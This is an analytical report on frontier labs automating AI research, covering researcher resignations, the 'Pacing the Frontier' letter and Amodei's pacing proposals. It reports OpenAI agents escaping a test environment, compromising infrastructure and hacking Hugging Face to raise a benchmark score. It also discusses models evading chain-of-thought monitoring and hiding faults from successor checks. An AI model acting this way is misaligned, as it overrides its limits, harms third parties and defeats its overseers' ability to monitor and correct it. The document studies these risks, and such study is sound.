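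OpenAI says that its reasons for automating research do not mean that rapid recursive self-improvement is "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It wants informed democratic choices about whether and how to proceed, and admits that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely. Its earlier post *AI progress and recommendations* counted whether the whole field should slow down near this point among "global decisions". But OpenAI has set a date for the automated researcher, March 2028, and none for the democratic choice, so the system may already be at work while the public is still debating whether to proceed.

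### Pachocki's conscious choice

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on the same day, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague saw the first results that convinced them they could train models to reason at scale. They stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime. Based on internal results, he now strongly expects that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and he fears that nobody is prepared for the consequences.

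He gives three reasons for continuing. OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is defence, since people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and defend against rogue agents. He also hopes for new therapies and material abundance, but mentions these only briefly because he finds the next few years more urgent.

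In the essay, Pachocki calls AI's growing role in its own development a "natural conclusion of sustained technological progress". But he says that greatly accelerating the research is not necessarily the right thing for the field to do collectively. He writes that the current path leads there, and that "we all need to make a conscious choice on how to proceed". He recommends combining better alignment and human involvement with a coordinated slowdown.

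These positions are consistent if Pachocki means that companies could leave the path together but not individually. He is then making the competition argument for building AI, while hoping that companies can escape the competition. OpenAI's own decision to focus on automated research weakens this argument, because it helps create the competition that he says leaves the company no alternative. Pachocki does accept some limits, saying that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness and that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

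### How Anthropic's staff experienced the handover

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) is the most detailed account of what people inside a lab hand over to AI and how they feel about it. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts of work with Claude Code from February and August of that year.

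Staff delegated work to Claude that was easy to check, self-contained, unimportant or dull. On average, they said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. One engineer was less likely to use Claude the more exciting a task seemed. Staff kept high-level planning and design decisions that called for taste or knowledge of the organisation for themselves. More than half thought they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

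Many said this boundary was shifting. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps, first only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute. The shift also appears in the transcripts, where the number of actions Claude took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to 21 between February and August. Design and planning rose from 1% to nearly 10% of its use, though part of that increase could come from different teams adopting it.

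The staff had mixed feelings. Some were delighted to attempt work they had never dared to try, or found they cared more about what the code did than about writing it. Others missed the craft, or missed junior colleagues who now took their questions to Claude. One said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Another was optimistic in the short term but thought AI would eventually do everything and make them irrelevant. They still used Claude more. When Anthropic asked about their future roles, many found it hard to say what their careers would look like in a few years.

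Several people in the study worried about what the study calls the paradox of supervision. People need coding skills to check Claude's work, but may lose those skills by leaving the coding to Claude. One engineer sometimes chose to work without Claude to stay sharp. A senior engineer was relieved to have learned the hard way, and thought someone starting out today would need a lot of deliberate effort to do the same.

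The replies may be biased toward praise. Respondents worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and were asked for their names at the start of the questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, and the interviewers took the first 53 people to respond. The complaints are probably more reliable than the praise, because staff had little to gain by complaining to their employer under their own names.

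Much of the study is now out of date. In August 2025 staff reported being about 50% more productive with Claude. In the March 2026 poll, the median answer was about four times as much output, a gain of roughly 300%. Both figures are no better than guesses by the people involved. By May 2026 one employee had gone about five months without writing any code. The worry about supervision in 2025 was mostly about the future, but another employee described a loss of oversight that had already happened. They told colleagues that on days when everything works, "nothing I do matters", and that on days when everything breaks, they realise they have lost track of what they have been doing.

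People have handed planning over to AI more slowly than coding, and not only at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. Because experts could delegate the most, there is good reason to worry about where future experts will come from.

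### One decision or many small ones

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and co-founder, said in a December 2025 Guardian interview headlined *"The biggest decision yet"* that humanity would have to make one enormous decision, probably between 2027 and 2030, about whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He said that letting them do so could set off a beneficial intelligence explosion or be the moment when people lose control. He was optimistic about aligning systems up to roughly human level, but worried about what would happen once they were designing systems smarter than themselves.

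OpenAI's target of March 2028 falls early in Kaplan's period. But nobody has arranged for humanity to make a decision in those years, and a decision that big may not be put to people as a single question.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without deciding to give it up, and without any AI system rebelling or seeking power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. If AI could fill these roles more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve people. People would keep their votes and legal rights, but these would matter less. Each replacement would make sense to whoever made it, and those who held back would lose out to competitors.

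The argument is about whole societies, but something similar could happen inside a lab. Anthropic's staff could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it, so the company introduced an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, so the decision was sensible. The company also has more research ideas than it can pursue. Suppose Claude ranks a thousand ideas and the researchers discuss only the top five. They would still make the final choice and could truthfully say that they set the direction, but Claude would have rejected the other 995 before anyone looked at them. A year later, they might discuss only the top one to save time.

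Such a drift is still hypothetical, and the strongest evidence against it is that labs can still stop. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It then paused some training for two weeks. People clearly had final authority and used it. In August, OpenAI tightened the rules for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, and the computing power given to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. However, about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI hadn't been trying to reduce the total, so this wasn't a failure of control, but it suggests that a decision about one system can leave the general direction of research almost unchanged.

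People have also delegated a great deal without losing control. Ministers depend on civil servants who know far more than they do, and can still overrule them. But civil servants are also citizens who pay taxes and use hospitals, and they can leak a document or resign in protest. Ministers also have time to read at least the important papers. A government that made a billion decisions a month would be much harder to supervise, even if every official were honest.

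Kaplan and Kulveit may both be partly right. Somebody would have to make a distinct decision to start a training run that no person can interrupt. But by then, the people deciding might depend on AI for most of their information and might no longer have the skills to do the research without it. A lab could reduce this danger by writing down in advance which decisions people will keep and how much of the evidence they will examine themselves, and by letting outsiders check. At least some of the small steps would then be choices that somebody has to defend.

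### Giving alignment research to AI

Part of the plan is to have AI do the research meant to make AI safe. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The team broke up less than a year later, but OpenAI kept the idea. It now says that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, and Pachocki writes that the urgency of this work is one reason OpenAI doesn't put more effort into making its models better at mathematics.

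One argument for the plan is that if AI makes capability research ten times faster while people do safety research at the old pace, safety falls further behind every month. Some safety problems may also be too hard for people to solve alone. Pachocki says that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation, or how models apply what they learned in training to new situations, and he doubts that they can develop one soon without more powerful AI. He adds that safety methods have often depended on capability advances, as when reasoning models made it possible to monitor a model's written reasoning.

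An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 gives the plan some support. It tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, because people will be in roughly the weak model's position if AI becomes smarter than they are. Anthropic measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak model's score on its own and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran tests and shared their findings, closed 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, or about $22 an hour.

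However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because they had a score to show which ones worked, but no such score exists for whether a superintelligence is honest. Pachocki notes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. If so, automated research may speed up capabilities more than alignment, because progress in capabilities is fairly easy to score.

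Labs also have to give safety research enough resources. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. Even so, most of Anthropic's automated research is not about safety, and the argument that AI must help with alignment can't justify that part.

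The main objection to the plan is that it is circular. People want AI to do alignment research because they don't know how to make AI trustworthy, but they would have to trust the AI to accept its results. A model with hidden aims might produce safety methods that leave those aims intact. Problems could also arise without deliberate deception. Pachocki warns that after enough training towards very hard objectives, a model whose thoughts seem aligned can learn to bend its reasoning to reach the goal. A model rewarded for convincing safety results might learn to produce results that are convincing whether or not they are correct.

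Defenders have a good answer as long as people can check the AI's work, which is often easier than doing it. A student can verify a proof they could not have found themselves. People could also start with a model too weak to deceive them, use it to help align a slightly stronger one, and continue in small steps. Neither approach requires anyone to completely trust an AI that does research.

The difficulty is keeping checks independent of the systems they check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model has a 10% chance of developing a serious hidden fault, that models inherit their predecessors' faults, and that checks catch 90% of faults, which developers then fix. If the checks are independent, the chance that a model has an undetected fault stays at about 1%, because checks on the next model will probably catch any fault missed in the current one. Now suppose that each model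 checks its own successor, and that a faulty model never reports the fault it passes on. A fault missed once then remains in every later model. The chance that this has happened is nearly 10% after ten generations and about 40% after fifty.

OpenAI's main independent check is chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing it out. Pachocki hopes to repair the method, partly by training monitors that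 look directly at what happens inside the network. Meanwhile, the models are becoming more capable and taking on more of the research.

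## Refusing or slowing the work from inside

Some researchers think the labs are moving too fast for anyone to check their models properly. A researcher who believes this can leave, stay and say so in public, or stay and work on making the systems safe. Many combine the last two, and some who leave one lab soon join another. They all think people can still affect how AI turns out, but they disagree about where one person can affect it most.

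### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. In a series of posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. The posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

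Coxon also explained why people who believe this keep building. In his account, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed in translation, many people at OpenAI haven't really absorbed the danger to civilisation. He said people at Anthropic understand it well but expect nobody else to act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first. Coxon, an insider, rejects this argument for having a careful lab at the front.

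Coxon objected that a private company has no business taking such a gamble. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call the labs' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it. He also thought that trying to solve alignment at racing speed makes sense only for someone extraordinarily sure that no better course exists, and he believed one did. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. He thought this warning had made an agreement among American labs more feasible. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he said might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our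 lives’* (2026) reported.

At the end he asked other researchers if they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". They could tell themselves it was happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His charge that neither company is acting responsibly is mainly about taking part in the race at all. He expected safety compromises to come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, part of the competitive pressure that lab staff describe comes from their own beliefs about rivals.

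Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up that money makes his stated reason for leaving more credible. He attacked both Anthropic and OpenAI, and described OpenAI's staff in less flattering terms, even though he still owns OpenAI shares and might gain from damaging a competitor.

### Agreement from inside

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it. His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising AI systems more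 capable than their supervisors, said extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years.

Spread evenly over the decade, Hubinger's 10% comes to just over 1% a year, almost exactly the yearly risk that Charles Jones made up for his model of growth and extinction. In that model, fairly risk-averse people stop using AI after four and a half years. The comparison is rough, because Hubinger probably expects most of the danger to come with superintelligence, not at a steady rate. His figure is also a personal judgement about something that has never happened. As The Next Web notes, many serious researchers give far lower figures, some close to zero.

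Marks added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If the most worried employees resign, those who remain will be less worried on average, and the lab may become more reckless. Marks's remark suggests that this hasn't happened at Anthropic, at least among senior staff. But people worried about AI founded the company, and many of its senior staff presumably joined for that reason, so other labs might not show the same pattern.

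Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, found the replies more shocking than the resignation. He titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. His reaction is easy to understand, since people who see a one-in-ten chance that their industry will kill everyone, yet keep working in it, seem either not to mean it or not to care. But they may think their own work lowers the risk. Hubinger works on alignment, so he can believe this without contradicting himself. Coxon would have found it much harder to believe, because his job was to make models more capable. They may have drawn opposite conclusions from similar fears partly because they had different jobs.

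Speaking out from inside also depends on an employer who tolerates it. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10–25%, according to a syndicated article on NDTV, so Hubinger's estimate was in line with what his chief executive had said. Writing the same post would have been much riskier for an employee of a company whose leaders dismissed the danger.

### Earlier departures

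The four other researchers NDTV names left the big labs for more varied reasons than its account suggests. It presents them, like Coxon, as having quit over fears of AI doom.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Within weeks he was doing similar work at Anthropic. He objected to OpenAI's priorities, but not to building frontier models at a more careful company.

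Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same spring because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares, but he didn't know that when he refused, so his decision is among the best evidence of motive that any departing researcher has given. He did not join another lab and now writes scenarios of how AI might develop and plans for slowing it down.

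Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises, including AI. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon permitting what NDTV calls "killer drones". His concern is what people will do with AI that obeys them. Better alignment would not remove that concern and might make it worse, because more obedient weapons are more useful.

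The number of researchers who have quit "over safety" is a poor measure of how many of them want AI development to slow down. A better-run lab would resolve Leike's complaint. Turner objects to the army using AI models, and he would still object if development nearly stopped, as long as the army could use existing ones.

### Reasons to stay and reasons to go

Researchers who stay usually give the same reason Anthropic gives for building frontier models, which is that safety researchers need such models to study. NDTV's article compares this to spaceflight, where engineers can learn a lot on the ground but can't really test a spacecraft without sending it to space. The comparison is partly fair, but building frontier models puts everyone else at risk too, not just people who volunteered for it as a test pilot does.

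A researcher can also study existing models without helping to train their successors. Most of the access to those models is currently inside the labs, which is a reason to work there. That reason will weaken if outside evaluators get the same access as employees, as Amodei now proposes.

Another common reason for staying is that those who quit over safety "will simply be replaced". But the effect of being replaced depends on the job. A pretraining researcher who leaves at least slows model development slightly, while an alignment researcher who leaves may be replaced by someone who cares less about the work. Someone who thinks the race is too fast should therefore mostly want pretraining researchers to leave and alignment researchers to stay, as long as the alignment work does more than make the next model easier to sell.

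Some people stay in capability work despite being uncomfortable with it. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter on pacing AI, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now "I kind of wish it was harder". He would presumably still report any improvement he found to his team, so his wish by itself doesn't slow the work.

Staff could also act on Coxon's appeal to demand different conditions by threatening to leave together. OpenAI's employees showed the power of such a threat in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and he was back within days. Nobody appears to have made a comparable threat over the pace of development. It would be harder to organise, because the staff who wanted Altman back were also protecting the value of their shares, while a slowdown might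 cost them money.

### The July letter

The largest joint action by lab employees so far is the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The signers say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signers see a real risk that AI's capabilities will then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing everyone together. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

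The letter's signers want to be able to slow down later, with a third party to make sure that everyone does. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, although NDTV's article describes the letter as a call for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and said "They don't want a pause" to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

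More than 1,100 people had signed the letter at launch, and 1,224 had signed a day later. They included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Leike also signed, as an Anthropic employee. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints Andrew Trask's count from the first evening, which uses LinkedIn to estimate the size of each company's staff.

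| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are low partly because LinkedIn's headcounts include all employees, such as sales staff and lawyers, and because the letter had been public for only a few hours. Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, which fits the company's reputation. But Anthropic's chief executive had also signed, which may have made it easier for staff to sign and a little awkward not to. Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's xAI was missing.

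Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape its language. The letter is therefore better evidence of agreement between managers and many of their researchers than of a workers' revolt. It suggests that both groups think they may soon need a way to slow the work, and that none of them can build one alone.

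They agree on much less when they write in their own words. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll says the world may soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping and promises to fight any pause that threatens to last forever. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wants the labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

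The wording is loose enough for all of them, and Mowshowitz regards this as skilful drafting. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called it "softpedaling". He most harshly criticized the words "To realize AI's potential", which he thought present AI as a good thing that needs only a little extra care. He liked the admission that society might need to gain time to address "emerging risks", but found that phrase ambiguous, since the public could take it to mean today's hacking incidents while the signers have human extinction in mind. A government that thinks it is being asked for better cybersecurity may build the wrong tools. But if the letter had mentioned extinction, fewer of the people whose support matters most would probably have signed it.

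The employees asked the government to act. In early September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws in turn asked the labs to pace development together, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

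### Amodei's argument for pacing

Later in September, Amodei went beyond the letter he had signed and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the labs must slow down now. He begins with his reasons for wanting AI. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He still hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

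Two developments changed his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that, since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thinks this could outrun people's ability to control it and must be "pursued very carefully, if at all". The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He refuses to treat the attack as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

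He proposes three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

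Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators too, which outsiders can check. Musk posted "Dario is right", which doesn't commit him to anything. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

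The step that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted would not by itself slow development, since a lab can keep working at full speed while evaluators monitor it. The slowing comes in the second step, which no lab can take alone. Labs may have trouble taking it even together, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. A writer for Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the one most likely to raise antitrust problems.

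Amodei also explains why he didn't support the pause that an open letter called for in 2023. The question then was "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were too weak to deceive or hack in any serious way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. His position resembles Bostrom's advice to move quickly until AGI is possible and then wait before full deployment.

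The argument is reasonable for laboratory work on alignment. It is much weaker for political work, which can be done without a dangerous model. The July signers complained that the world lacks the tools for pacing AI, but governments could have spent the previous three years building them. Some of the design work had already begun by 2023, when the proposal *Coordinated Pausing* described four ways, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty, in which labs might stop when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

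### Pacing, pausing and stopping

Pacing means that AI keeps improving, but more slowly than it could. Amodei says it doesn't mean halting training. A pause means that capabilities stay where they are for a time, as Coxon's temporary ban would require. Stopping means that nobody goes further, either until some condition is met or permanently. One example is the conditional ban on superintelligence that Hinton supported in 2025. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that over 50,000 people had signed the call for it. The ban would still allow weaker AI, including systems for medicine.

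Pacing can delay danger longer than a pause, although it sounds like the mildest of the three options. Suppose that models would become dangerous in 12 months at today's speed. A six-month pause followed by a return to full speed would move that date to 18 months. Working at half speed would move it to 24 months, but cutting speed by a tenth would add only about 40 days. To gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants, the labs would have to work at between a half and a third of their present speed. If the danger is three years away instead, between three-quarters and three-fifths would be enough. A promise of pacing therefore commits a lab to very little unless the lab says how much it will slow down.

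In November Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes laws that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

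His concern about authoritarian states is a good objection to democracies stopping alone, but not to a verified agreement that includes China, which is close to what his own third step aims for. Inspectors who could confirm that a Chinese lab was training at half speed could probably also confirm that it had stopped, since an idle data centre is easier to recognise than a slow one. He would then have to argue against stopping on the grounds that people would lose benefits by waiting.

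The same essay gives Amodei's fullest account of why a worried person might build AI instead of refusing to. He thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because careful builders can change the odds. They can also influence their rivals through what he calls a race to the top. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, researchers can put pressure on a lab by refusing to join it, without leaving the industry.

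In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead its rivals about what researchers value. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so encourages others to join both races. Amodei concedes that leading speeds up the field, and that a lab in second place can still raise others' standards, though less strongly. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade if even the safest lab isn't safe enough. He can cite Hubinger, who said in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

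## What interviews and surveys of researchers have found

Evan Hubinger, Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei chose to publish their views, but most people who train frontier models have published nothing about why they do it. Interviews and surveys are the main way to hear from them. Hardly any of these studies set out to examine motive, so the evidence they provide about it comes mostly from questions about other topics.

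### Twenty-five interviews on automated AI research

Field and colleagues asked researchers what they expect to happen once AI can do AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 were research scientists at frontier labs and four had left one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

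Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They usually reasoned that it would speed up everything else that could go wrong, an idea that came up in 18 interviews. One lab researcher called it a "superset worry". In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. The few who were not very worried were largely academics, so most of the lab researchers probably saw automating their own field as a serious danger while working at companies that were pursuing it.

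Seventeen participants described roughly the same route to automation, in which models first become very good at coding, then take on parts of research projects, and finally run whole projects. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it would follow naturally from automated research, although they disagreed widely about its timing and speed.

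The researchers' language suggests that few of them saw building more capable systems as a personal decision. A professor in China predicted that once people slow the process down, companies will try to "remove the humans, by all means". A researcher at a frontier lab, discussing whether labs would sell their best models, spoke of the incentives "for them to trade with the rest of the world", calling the labs "them" despite working at one. But the interviewer had asked what "organizations" would do, which invites an answer in the third person, and a forecast about companies in general doesn't show what the speaker wants.

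In the study's abstract, Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 expected labs to reserve their strongest coding and research models increasingly for internal or government use. In the body of the paper, only 20 people gave a clear answer. Ten expected labs to keep such models to themselves, four expected a public release, and six gave a mixed answer. Ten out of 20 is the safer figure, because even counting all six mixed answers as "increasingly internal" gives a total of only 16. Field and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have included people such as the PhD student who expected labs to keep their largest model and sell a cheaper one trained to imitate it.

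The abstract also lists concentration of power among the concerns participants raised most often, but in the detailed results it came up in only six interviews. The results are the better source for the study's numbers.

The reasons people gave for their forecasts were mostly commercial. In 12 interviews they mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors, and in ten they mentioned the shortage of computing power, which a lab can either rent to customers or use for its own research. A former lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. On the other side, people in ten interviews said that labs need revenue and investors. A start-up founder said that many researchers care mainly about superintelligence while their employers "need to raise another $20 billion every year". If he is right, researchers' reasons for building a successor model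 may be sincere but have little to do with why the company pays for it.

Participants disagreed about whether governments should set red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response if a lab crossed them. A precise limit, such as a test score, may miss the danger it is meant to catch, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Many sceptics of red lines preferred requiring labs to report how much of their research they had automated. So even people who described an intelligence explosion as a natural next step thought governments could do something useful about it.

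### Why labs and universities disagree

All seven lab researchers said they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and that these discussions were encouraged at work. Academics had often given the idea little thought. Lab researchers mostly expected to reach automated research by steadily improving existing methods, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas.

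Field and colleagues attribute this to different epistemic cultures, meaning shared habits for deciding what counts as evidence and which questions are serious. A professor said that in universities "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student thought that anyone there who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot, and a lab researcher suggested that academics feared for their funding. AI has also disappointed academics for decades. People at the labs, by contrast, had watched models improve first-hand. A former lab researcher recalled hearing repeated arguments that progress would stop, and seeing each turn out to be false.

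Participants also suggested that believers in AGI tend to leave universities for the labs, so agreement inside a lab may partly reflect whom it hires. Sceptics added that investors reward labs for making large promises, while reviewers penalise academics for doing so.

Outsiders should give lab researchers' forecasts of rapid progress more weight if the researchers believe them because they have seen better evidence, but the researchers' agreement tells outsiders very little if it exists because believers apply for the jobs. The four people who had left labs offer a test, since they had worked inside one but no longer had to fit in there. They had mixed views on how clear the path was, which counts slightly against the idea that anyone who sees the evidence is convinced. But four people is a small sample, and people with doubts may be more likely to leave.

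Seeing sceptics proved wrong is also selective evidence. People at a successful lab remember the critics who were wrong, but have less reason to remember confident believers who were wrong, such as Good, who expected machines to overtake people by 1978.

The divide has exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher thought change would be gradual and dismissed the "all or nothing" picture of a sudden breakthrough. Participants who knew the Chinese research community described a different attitude. The professor in China said companies there "just want to use AI to make some money". People with experience of Germany and Britain reported more scepticism there than in Silicon Valley. These remarks come from a handful of people and are a poor basis for comparing countries.

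Seven lab researchers are also too few to show how common a view is in the labs. Even if only 65% of all lab researchers regularly discussed AI improving itself, everyone in a random group of seven would say they did about one time in 20 (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.049).

Field and colleagues found seven of their 25 participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample was not random. Some of the personal contacts came from MATS, a programme that trains people in AI safety research. The academics had probably thought about self-improving AI more than most academics, so the gap between universities and labs may be wider than the study suggests. The lab researchers may have been more worried about safety than their colleagues, in which case the study overstates concern about safety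 at the labs.

### The answers about motive that nobody published

Field and colleagues began their private interviews with 25 researchers, seven of them at frontier labs, by asking, "What brought you to work on [your research]? What is your motivation?" They don't report any of the answers. Their subject was automated research and its risks, and the opening question may have served mainly to put people at ease. Readers may never learn what the researchers said, because the interviewer told participants that he would delete the anonymised transcripts once the research was complete.

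The published material has other limits as a guide to motive. Participants could skip questions and check their quotations before publication, which gave them a chance to leave out the embarrassing remarks that would have revealed the most. Field alone drew the themes from the transcripts, so nobody can tell whether a second reader would have found the same ones. For the charts, he had Claude sort each participant's views into categories. When only 20 people answer a question, moving one of them to another category changes a result by five percentage points.

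Earlier interview studies of automated AI research were even smaller. Field and colleagues cite one with eight researchers and another with five, both mainly about what might hold the technology back. Anthropic's study of its own staff covered many more lab employees, but it was about how they used Claude in their work.

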